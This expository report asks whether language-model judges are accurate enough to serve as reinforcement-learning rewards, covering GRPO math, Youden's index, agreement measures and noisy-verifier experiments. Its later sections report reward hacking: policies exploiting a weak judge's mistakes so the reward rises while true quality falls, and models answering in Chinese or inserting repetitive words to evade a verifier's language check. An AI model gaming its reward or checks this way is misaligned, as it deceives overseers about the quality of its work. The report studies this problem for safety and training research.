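# Do language model judges agree with experts well enough to train on? Measured agreement and the reward errors reinforcement learning tolerates

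## Language model judges, reward errors and measures of agreement

A language model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Researchers use these judges because much of what language models write, such as medical answers, legal memos and stories, has no answer key, and expert graders are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies in medicine that used one: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. A judge's grade can also be the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several outputs, and the judge grades them. The training algorithm then makes the outputs with better grades more likely, so the policy also learns from the judge's errors.

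Li and colleagues tabulated how often language model judges agreed with clinical experts in 13 medical studies, and the median agreement was 83% of items. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards for mathematics problems in a training run, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, about four points short of a run with clean rewards. If a policy can learn despite that much noise, a judge that disagrees with the clinical expert on 17% of items looks safe by a wide margin.

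To conclude from the second figure that the first is good enough, we have to assume that disagreeing with a physician is the same as giving a wrong reward, and that the judge's wrong rewards are as random as the flips in the experiment. Checking either assumption requires defining some terms.

### How a judge produces a reward

In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the question and the output, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict of "acceptable" or "not acceptable", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A judge used this way is a verifier, the general term for anything that assigns the reward. Answer checkers for mathematics and test suites for code are also verifiers.

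A rubric splits the verdict into criteria. The judge marks each one as met or not met, and the points add up to a score. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer includes advice to seek emergency care, and another that it lists the warning signs. An output that earns 7 of 10 points gets a reward of 0.7. Alternatively, the developer can set a pass mark and turn the score back into a 1 or a 0.

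The judge can also compare two outputs and name the better one. Training needs a number for each output, so these preferences have to be converted into scores. Comparing every pair among eight outputs takes 28 comparisons. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) instead compared each model's medical summary with that of one fixed reference model, which would take seven comparisons for eight candidates. It ran each comparison in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position, and declared a winner only if the same summary won both times. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also uses both orders but averages the two results. Two scores imply a preference, so judges that score outputs can be compared with judges that choose between them.

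### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method, meaning that it makes sampled outputs more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt together with the output's own. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out a step in four stages. The policy samples a group of outputs to one prompt; the verifier gives each a reward; the algorithm converts rewards into advantages; and the update changes the policy's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage of output *i* is

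A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

Suppose the policy writes eight outputs, three good and five bad, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each good output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each bad one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

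If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the bad outputs, the group has four 1s and four 0s. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every accepted output gets +1.00 and every rejected one gets −1.00. The wrongly accepted output rises from −0.77 to +1.00, and the step reinforces it as strongly as a good one. The three good outputs, though graded correctly, drop from +1.29 to +1.00 because they now stand out less from their group. If the verifier instead rejects one good output, the group has two 1s and six 0s.

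| | No errors | One bad output accepted | One good output rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Standard deviation | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| Advantage of each accepted output | +1.29 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of each rejected output | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Average advantage of good outputs minus that of bad ones | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.54 |

In the bottom row, the good outputs still average higher than the bad ones after either error, so the step as a whole still pushes the model in the right direction, but less strongly. Flipping all eight rewards gives the good outputs −1.29 and the bad ones +0.77, so the step pushes the model in the wrong direction. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all of a question's outputs together, as in this last case, but they trained with PPO, an older policy-gradient method in which a second network estimates the baseline.

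If all eight outputs receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct. A very lenient judge produces more of them.

### Error rates and Youden's index

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good outputs that it rejects. With rewards of 1 and 0, a good output earns 1 − FNR on average and a bad one earns FPR. The difference between the two is Youden's index:

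J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. When J = 0, a bad output is as likely to earn the reward as a good one, and when J is negative, the bad output is more likely to earn it.

Rad and colleagues show that in GRPO the expected advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The worked example fits this formula. Accepting one bad output of five gives FPR = 0.2, J = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 0.8/0.5 = 1.60. Rejecting one good output of three gives J = 0.667 and σ = 0.433, so the gap is 0.667/0.433 = 1.54.

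If noise flips every reward with the same probability *p*, then FPR and FNR both equal *p*, and

J = 1 − p − p = 1 − 2p

J is 0.8 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. If the medical judge's 17% disagreement with the physicians consisted of flips of this kind, J would be 0.66. This conversion assumes that the physicians are always right and that the errors are symmetric.

Verifiers whose error rates have been measured seldom accept wrong answers and reject correct ones at similar rates. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, giving J = 0.90. A language model verifier on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for J = 0.50. On other test sets, a reward model (a network trained to output a score) accepted only 2.0% of wrong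 answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for J = 0.59. The last two have similar J values, but the language model verifier rewards a third of wrong answers and the reward model almost none. Because a policy in training searches for reward, the two will be very different to train against.

### What the agreement measures report, and what they hide

Calculating FPR, FNR and J requires knowing which outputs are actually good. For legal memos or medical advice, there is usually only expert opinion to go on, so researchers report how closely a judge agrees with experts. They use several measures of agreement, and the values are not interchangeable.

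**Agreement rate** is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If a physician accepts 90 of 100 answers and a judge accepts all 100, they agree on 90%. Yet the judge is useless as a source of reward, since it accepts every bad answer and has J = 0. The agreement rate doesn't show how much of the match comes from one verdict being common.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for that. Writing p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall share of acceptances,

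κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For the judge that accepts everything, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so κ = 0. The correction is also large in real data. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of language model answers to questions about eye conditions, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident gave the same accuracy rating 83.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.664. This is an example of expert–expert agreement, which measures how often two experts give the same verdict on the same items and is the natural yardstick for a judge.

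Kappa depends on the mix of items, though the value alone does not show this. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs are good and 0.59 if 90% are.

**Rank correlation** suits scores better than verdicts. Spearman's version converts each rater's scores to ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected practising attorneys' evaluations on 30 legal tasks, with outputs built at three levels of quality. Pairwise preferences recovered the intended order with a mean correlation of 0.908, while rubric scores reached only 0.150. The way a judgment is requested can therefore matter a great deal, even when the judges are experts.

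Rank correlation doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scores every output one point above the expert has a perfect rank correlation with the expert but never gives the same score. This may be harmless for GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes a constant bonus, but with a pass mark the extra point produces false positives. Yang and colleagues computed their correlations within each task. A correlation pooled over many questions can look good merely because the judge can tell easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help GRPO because it compares only outputs to the same prompt.

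**Macro F1** treats the expert's verdicts as correct and scores the judge on each label separately. For the label "accept", precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that the expert shares, recall is the share of the expert's acceptances that the judge also makes, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.95 on "accept" and 0 on "reject", for a macro F1 of 0.47. The average does not show which label lowered it, and when one label is rare, a few items can change it noticeably.

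All of these measures also stay the same if the judge and the expert trade places, so they don't distinguish a judge that wrongly accepts from one that wrongly rejects, a difference that matters for training. Either kind of error can lower J too, but researchers can report its two components separately.

### The trainable range

A developer wants to know whether training on a judge's reward improves outputs, as measured independently of that judge. In this report, the "trainable range" is the set of conditions under which it does.

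The independence is essential. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) track two curves during training. The verifier reward is the average reward that the imperfect verifier gives, and the policy is optimized for it. The oracle reward is the average that a perfect verifier would have given the same outputs. The verifier reward can rise while the oracle reward stays flat or falls, so a rising verifier reward doesn't by itself show that a run is inside the range.

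Egashira and colleagues could compute the oracle reward because they used arithmetic problems. Open-ended tasks need a substitute, such as experts who grade without knowing which model wrote each answer, or a judge that was not used in training. For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues used GPT-4o and human raters in the final evaluation rather than their best reward model, since the policy might have learned to exploit that model.

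A run still counts as inside the range if it improves and then stalls below the level clean rewards would have reached, but not if it ends worse than it began. Some runs improve at first and get worse later, so whether they count depends on when training stops. The range therefore depends on the policy, the task and the length of training as well as on the judge. Lv and colleagues found, for instance, that a Llama model tolerated far less noise than the Qwen model that had tolerated having 40% of its rewards flipped.

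Researchers differ on what measured agreement shows about whether a judge's errors are ones reinforcement learning can tolerate. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge need only be better than chance, because with any J above zero, noise slows training but the final accuracy is the same as with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues argue that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In their account, random errors, which don't depend on other features of outputs of the same quality, mostly slow training. But a policy can learn to produce a feature that triggers wrong acceptances, and then even a verifier that made few errors at the start can ruin training. A third view is that agreement with experts does not give an error rate, because experts often disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues' four medical experts disagreed on about four-fifths of the summary pairs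 they compared.

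## The view that a judge need only be better than chance

On this view, reinforcement learning averages over so many graded outputs that random grading errors mostly cancel. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. If they are right, almost any judge that agrees with experts more than chance would predict is usable, and a developer with a mediocre judge can spend money on more training instead of a better judge.

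### Why the training signal shrinks in proportion to J

Take a single prompt, and let *p* be the probability that the policy's output is bad. If the verifier's errors are random, good outputs earn 1 − FNR on average and bad ones FPR, so the average reward is

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = (1 − FNR) − J × p

Subtracting this average and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages in a large group:

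good output: (1 − FNR − q) / σ = J × p / σ

bad output: (FPR − q) / σ = −J × (1 − p) / σ

The first minus the second is J/σ, the gap given earlier. For example, if p = 0.6, FPR = 0.3 and FNR = 0.1, then J is 0.6 and σ is about 0.50, so good outputs get an average advantage of +0.72 and bad ones −0.48. Good outputs have the higher expected advantage as long as J is above zero, however lenient or strict the verifier is.

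El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result for the whole update. For a given prompt, the expected gradient under random errors is the clean gradient multiplied by J and by the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. Both factors are positive, so the expected update points in the same direction as the clean one. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier is exactly J. These results leave out clipping, which limits how far one update can change an output's probability.

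### How the share of bad outputs changes during training

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a prediction about a whole training run. Theirs is a mean-field analysis, meaning that it follows the average change and ignores the luck of which outputs the policy happens to sample. In the simplest case, with one kind of good output and one kind of bad, the probability of a bad output changes at the rate

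dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because a step learns by contrasting good outputs with bad ones and so needs some of each. The other reflects how a language model's probabilities work: the same change in its parameters moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

Every other term is positive when *p* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides which way *p* moves. If J is above zero, *p* falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1. If J is zero, *p* has no tendency to move. If J is below zero, *p* rises towards 1, and training makes the policy worse. When the policy never answers a prompt well, *p* is exactly 1 and no verifier can help, because there is no good output to reinforce.

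In this analysis, the good kind of output that was most likely at the start of training crowds out the other good kinds, even when the verifier is perfect. This matters for stories and advice, where many different answers can be good.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their equation implies a longer wait if the policy has to become very reliable. With perfect rewards, σ shrinks as bad outputs become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the little signal that is left. A verifier that rejects some good outputs keeps the rewards varying, so σ doesn't shrink. The share of bad outputs then falls as 1/t instead of 1/t². Solving the equation numerically for FPR = FNR = 0.25, starting with half the outputs bad, shows how much this matters. The noisy run needs 2.4 times as many steps as the clean one to bring bad outputs down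 to 10%, 4.9 times as many to reach 1%, and 14 times as many to reach 0.1%. (These multiples are a calculation from the equation and do not appear in the paper.)

### The test on code generation

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, with unit tests as the accurate verifier. During training, they randomly flipped verdicts at chosen rates, independently for each output. Each run made two passes through the data (1,410 steps) with eight outputs per problem, and they ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

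| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Every row changed in the predicted direction. A verifier that wrongly accepted 70% of bad programs still improved the policy. But the noisy runs all ended below the clean one, and 1,410 steps are too few to tell whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction much better than the claim about the final result.

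Two rows also show that J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. J was 0.3 in both, but false negatives did less damage than false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the 1/t and 1/t² rates, but those rates favour the run with only false positives, which did worse. The standard deviation of the reward, σ, early in training is a better explanation. When 87% of outputs are bad, σ is 0.19 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so J/σ is more than twice as large for the first. Using groups of eight reduces this advantage, because most groups scored by the first verifier would contain no accepted output, but it doesn't reverse it.

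The run with J = −0.1 fits the equation less well. The policy should have got worse at about one-fifteenth of the speed at which clean rewards improved it, but it lost nearly all its performance. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer programs that exceed the length limit and get a reward of zero even when their approach is right, which would lower J further. Whatever the cause, a developer who believes a judge is slightly better than chance needs to be sure of it.

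### How many more samples a weak judge needs

The mean-field equation describes the average step, but a real step depends on a limited number of outputs and can go the wrong way by chance. A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how many more outputs a weak judge requires for the average update to be equally reliable.

The useful part of each output's contribution is proportional to J. The random part has a spread that changes little with J, since GRPO rescales rewards to a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over *n* independent outputs leaves the useful part unchanged and divides the random part by √n, so

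signal-to-noise ratio ∝ J × √n

To keep the ratio fixed, *n* has to grow as 1/J², which means about 4 times as many outputs at J = 0.5 as at J = 1, and 25 times as many at J = 0.2. The medical judge would need 2.3 times as many if its J were 0.66, as symmetric random errors would imply. That increase is feasible, which is the strongest practical argument for this view. Rad and colleagues' runs each used about 164,000 graded outputs, more than any panel of physicians could mark.

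The calculation assumes that the judge errs independently on each output. If the judge misreads a question and grades every answer to it wrongly, more answers to that question won't help, and the errors have to average out across questions instead.

A developer also has to establish that J is above zero, and the number of labelled examples needed for this also grows as 1/J². Under a guarantee derived by El Mansouri and colleagues, an estimate of J from 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers is within 0.108 of the true value with 95% confidence. The guarantee is conservative, but under it, nearly 1,500 expert-graded examples would not be enough to distinguish a judge with J = 0.1 from one that performs at chance.

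### Mathematics with 40% of the rewards flipped

The most striking result in favour of this view comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, sampling four outputs per question, and flipped between 0 and 50% of the rewards in steps of ten points. With 40% flipped, the model peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. Rates below 40% made little difference to the final score or to how quickly the model reached it. At 50%, training collapsed. Scores fluctuated more on two other tests, of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and the run with 20% flipped peaked above the clean one.

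A flip rate of 40% means J = 0.2, so the model should have learned at about a fifth of the normal speed. Yet its accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. Lv and colleagues argue that outputs with wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, and that training mostly brings out habits the model acquired before reinforcement learning began. They tested this by ignoring the answers and rewarding the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500, but its score later declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

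This weakens the 40% result as evidence. Training with a reward that carried no information about correctness came within two points of it, so most of the rise from 5% to 72% did not require a verifier that could recognise correct answers. But the collapse at 50% shows that a random reward was not enough in this set-up, and that the small remaining signal at 40% helped.

Gupta and Joshi report that the less tolerant Llama model in this study, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at a flip rate of 30%. J was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the Qwen run that succeeded. At a J of 0.4, the mean-field equation predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning and limit their conclusion to models that already reason well.

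They also tried open-ended questions, which are closer to what a language model judge would grade. They trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 questions, each with two answers that people had rated, and saved versions that identified the more helpful answer 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They then trained a policy with each version, and GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, but beat the one trained with the 65% version by a net 25%. Human evaluators' preferences were similar to GPT-4o's.

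A reward model with 65% accuracy is still clearly better than chance, so on this view the third policy should only have learned more slowly. Its poor results after 200 steps may only reflect slower learning. The weakest reward model's scores were also bunched around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the best model's scores, and Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of low accuracy from that of low variance. No perfect verifier exists for these questions, so it is also unknown how much the 85% model's errors hurt the policy trained with it.

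### The dispute over random rewards

Results on Qwen models and mathematics are also hard to interpret because these models can improve without accurate rewards. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article by a contributor to the research, reports that a University of Washington group improved Qwen's mathematics scores by 15 to 20 points or more using random or otherwise broken rewards. Correct rewards raised Qwen 2.5 Math 7B's score on MATH-500 by 24.6 points. If a reward with J = 0 can deliver most of the gain, a successful run with J = 0.2 provides little evidence of how much verifier error training can withstand.

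One explanation is clipping, which the mean-field analysis treats as negligible for small steps. Even when rewards are random, clipping favours outputs that already have a high probability under the model. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing code, which tends to lead to correct answers, so reinforcing this habit raises the score. Other models' habits don't correlate with correctness in the same way.

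Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B continued the same problem incorrectly and got the answer wrong. If Qwen has memorised many of these problems, almost any training that gets it to recall them could raise its score. The researchers who raised this point note that Qwen may instead be better at mathematics, and they propose testing the two explanations on problems that cannot have leaked.

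*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also cites Peter Chen and colleagues, who re-examine the effect in terms of how training balances exploring new outputs against exploiting familiar ones.

The dispute affects Rad and colleagues' results less than some others, because they included a run with J = 0. That run gained only 0.6 points, so their improvements at higher J seem to come from the verifier. A noise experiment without such a run can't rule out that the policy would have improved anyway.

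### Four ways to corrupt a test suite

Plesner and colleagues chose code for their experiments partly because a set of unit tests resembles a rubric, with the share of tests passed as the reward. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems from the standard MBPP set and validated on 90 others. Each problem had three tests, and the policy wrote 16 programs per problem.

The results for one problem form a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. Plesner and colleagues corrupted this table in four ways. The first flipped single entries independently, as if a judge had made a mistake on one criterion for one output. The second flipped whole rows, so that every verdict on a program was wrong. The third flipped whole columns, so that one test gave the wrong result for every program, and the fourth flipped the entire table. Each entry had the same chance of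 being wrong under all four methods. The scores below are the highest average share of validation tests passed during training, with a 10% flip rate.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The entire table | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each entry separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

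Errors shared by all the programs lowered performance by about a point, while errors that affected programs separately lowered it by three to five. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what Lv and colleagues assumed when they flipped all of a question's rewards together, expecting separate flips to be too mild to matter.

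The way GRPO handles unanimous groups suggests a reason. Suppose all eight outputs to a prompt are good. If the rewards are all correct, or all flipped, every advantage is zero. If the verifier wrongly rejects only one output, that output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the policy learns to avoid a good output. As the policy improves, more groups consist entirely of good outputs, so this can happen more often.

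Judges probably make both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight outputs to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Experiments that flip whole groups therefore probably overstate how much judge error training can tolerate.

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues used whole-table flips at rates up to 50% and trained Qwen3 8B three to six times at each rate. The score, averaged over two fixed points late in training, stayed within one percentage point of the clean baseline at flip rates up to 20%. It was 1.4 points below the baseline at 25% and 2.0 points below at 30%. The best score during training was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.817 at a 40% flip rate and 0.599 at 50%.

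The sharp fall after 30% fits the 1/J² calculation. A whole-table flip reverses all the advantages with probability *p* and otherwise leaves them unchanged, so on average they are J = 1 − 2p times their clean values. The number of samples needed is about 3 times the clean number at 20%, about 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%, while the length of training stays the same.

Gupta and Joshi summarise this work as showing that group-level flips of up to 15% keep the best score within two points of the clean run, but Plesner and colleagues now write that their estimates "do not establish a general tolerance threshold". At a flip rate of 20%, their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't account for the small number of validation problems. The effect also depends on the measure used. With 40% flipped, the share of problems solved by a single program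 fell from 81% to 76%, but the share solved by at least one of 16 programs did not change.

The baseline poses a more serious difficulty. Programs without a properly marked code block received a fixed penalty. Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt that penalty, so even at a 50% flip rate the policy learned to finish its answer in the right format. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487, partly because many of its responses ran out of space. In separate runs, the researchers drew false positives and false negatives independently for each group. With both rates at 50%, the verdicts carried no information about correctness, yet the score peaked at 0.781. Better formatting may therefore account for much of the rise from 0.487 to 0.900, which would make the policy look more tolerant of wrong verdicts than it is.

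They also ran a small test outside coding, training Qwen3 8B on 250 multiple-choice science questions with a related algorithm. The score rose from 0.540 before training to a best of 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.603 with 30% flipped. Each figure comes from a single run.

### What noise costs under a fixed budget

Developers train for a limited time, and many add a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to the model it started from. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs. Rad and colleagues' own equation gives the same result once they add a penalty. The reward pulls the policy towards good outputs and the penalty pulls it back towards the starting model. Random errors weaken the reward's pull, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

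How much verifier errors change the final accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy at which training settles. Suppose a policy starts with half its outputs good and the verifier has false positive and false negative rates of 0.25. With a penalty weight of 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 74%, compared with nearly 100% under clean rewards. With a weight of 0.1, it gives nearly 100% under either set of rewards. A developer who uses a light penalty can largely ignore this effect.

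El Mansouri and colleagues often found large losses in accuracy. They flipped rewards independently for each output, trained five small models with Dr. GRPO, and tested them on either GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, or the harder MATH. The table shows final accuracy in percent after training without any correction for the noise.

| Policy | Test | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
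| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

At J = 0.3, a Qwen model lost 27 points and a Llama model lost almost nothing. Lv and colleagues found the reverse, so model family alone doesn't explain which models tolerate noise. The training set-up accounts for some of the loss. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping, and that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

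El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the verifier's error rates and use them to correct the rewards. In Dr. GRPO, this means dividing every advantage by J, since subtracting the group's average already removes the other part of the correction. The correction raised Qwen3-4B from 39.5% to 45.2% at J = 0.7, and Qwen3-0.6B from 62.2% to 68.3% at J = 0.3. Such a simple rescaling recovers part of the loss, which supports the idea that noise mainly weakens the signal. Rescaling makes the average update the right size but magnifies the random part equally, so it can't replace the extra samples that a weak verifier requires.

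*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether extra samples close the gap. It trains Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and increasing the number of outputs per prompt. The gap in validation accuracy persists, and each increase in compute helps less than the one before. The paper concludes that compute can't substitute for a better verifier.

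This weakens the practical advice more than the theory. More outputs per prompt make each step more reliable, but the average step is still only about J times as large, so a noisy run also needs more steps. Rad and colleagues' claim is about what happens as the number of steps grows, and nobody has yet trained long enough to test it.

The same study found that false negatives harmed training faster than false positives, whereas Rad and colleagues found the opposite on code. Both results are consistent with J/σ. A verifier that makes only false negatives produces the smaller σ, and so the stronger signal, when most outputs are bad, while one that makes only false positives does so when most are good. The code model solved about 13% of its problems at the start, whereas even El Mansouri and colleagues' smallest model reached 74% on GSM8K. A developer may therefore want a strict judge while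 the policy mostly fails and a more lenient one once it mostly succeeds, though none of these studies tried switching.

### From random flips to model-based verifiers

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained on the verdicts of two existing reward models, whose errors, unlike injected flips, need not be random. The reward model with the higher J produced worse results in all three uncorrected comparisons. That was AceMath-7B-RM, the strict reward model described earlier, with a J of 0.59. The other, an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, had an FPR of 0.22 and an FNR of 0.32 on GSM8K, for a J of 0.46. Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% with AceMath and 72.6% with the other model under Dr. GRPO, and 72.4% and 76.5% under GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the other model.

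AceMath's many false negatives may have caused this, since false negatives were the more harmful error in the compute study on the same problems. The estimates of J could also be inaccurate. El Mansouri and colleagues measured false positives on correct solutions whose numbers they had altered, and a reward model may reject those more easily than a policy's own mistakes.

Plesner and colleagues tested a setup closer to a language model judge. They gave a model the program and its unit tests and asked it to predict, without running anything, whether each test would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B with these predictions as the reward and ran the real tests to measure its true progress. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the policy peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. When the real tests supplied the reward, it peaked at 0.900 and finished at 0.884. With a 4-billion-parameter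 judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652. Each result comes from a single run.

Both policies finished above their starting value of 0.487, so both judges were within the trainable range as defined here. Both judges also recognised more than 90% of passing results as passing. The smaller judge had lower precision, but precision also falls when the policy writes worse programs. Each judge graded only its own policy's outputs, so the comparison can't show whether the judge or the policy caused the lower precision.

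With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. Random errors with J above zero would not be expected to produce this pattern, because the policy could then raise its expected reward only by writing better programs. Plesner and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with the policy optimizing for the judge's mistakes, but they did not identify any particular mistake the policy had learned to exploit.

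## The view that the kind of error matters more than the rate

On this second view, a judge's average error rate cannot predict how training will go, because it describes the policy's current outputs, which training changes. A judge may wrongly accept one output in fifty because of a feature that only those outputs have. If the reward makes that feature common, the error becomes common too. A weakness in the judge that the policy had learned to exploit would explain the falling score in Plesner and colleagues' run with the smaller judge.

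The concern is older than language model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work from 2017 in which a few corrupted rewards were enough to cause nearly the worst possible result. They also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which showed that a policy trained on a learned reward model eventually overoptimizes it, so that a better score no longer means better output. That paper studied reward models that give a continuous score, and the newer experiments test whether the same thing happens with verifiers that only accept or reject.

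### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled four outputs per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with accurate rewards.

They then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. With random errors, the verifier accepted a fixed share of wrong answers or rejected a fixed share of correct ones. Systematic errors depended on what the output looked like. One verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, another accepted any answer close to the right one, and others accepted any output that contained a particular word. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved on its first attempt.

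| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts outputs with a word of assent | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts outputs with a word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

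The random errors gave J = 0.5, and Qwen lost at most 3.4 points to them. Egashira and colleagues call this outcome a delay, but in the run where half of OLMo's correct answers were rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

Systematic rejections did little harm, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything and J was close to zero. Both models still learned to avoid rejection and improved. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

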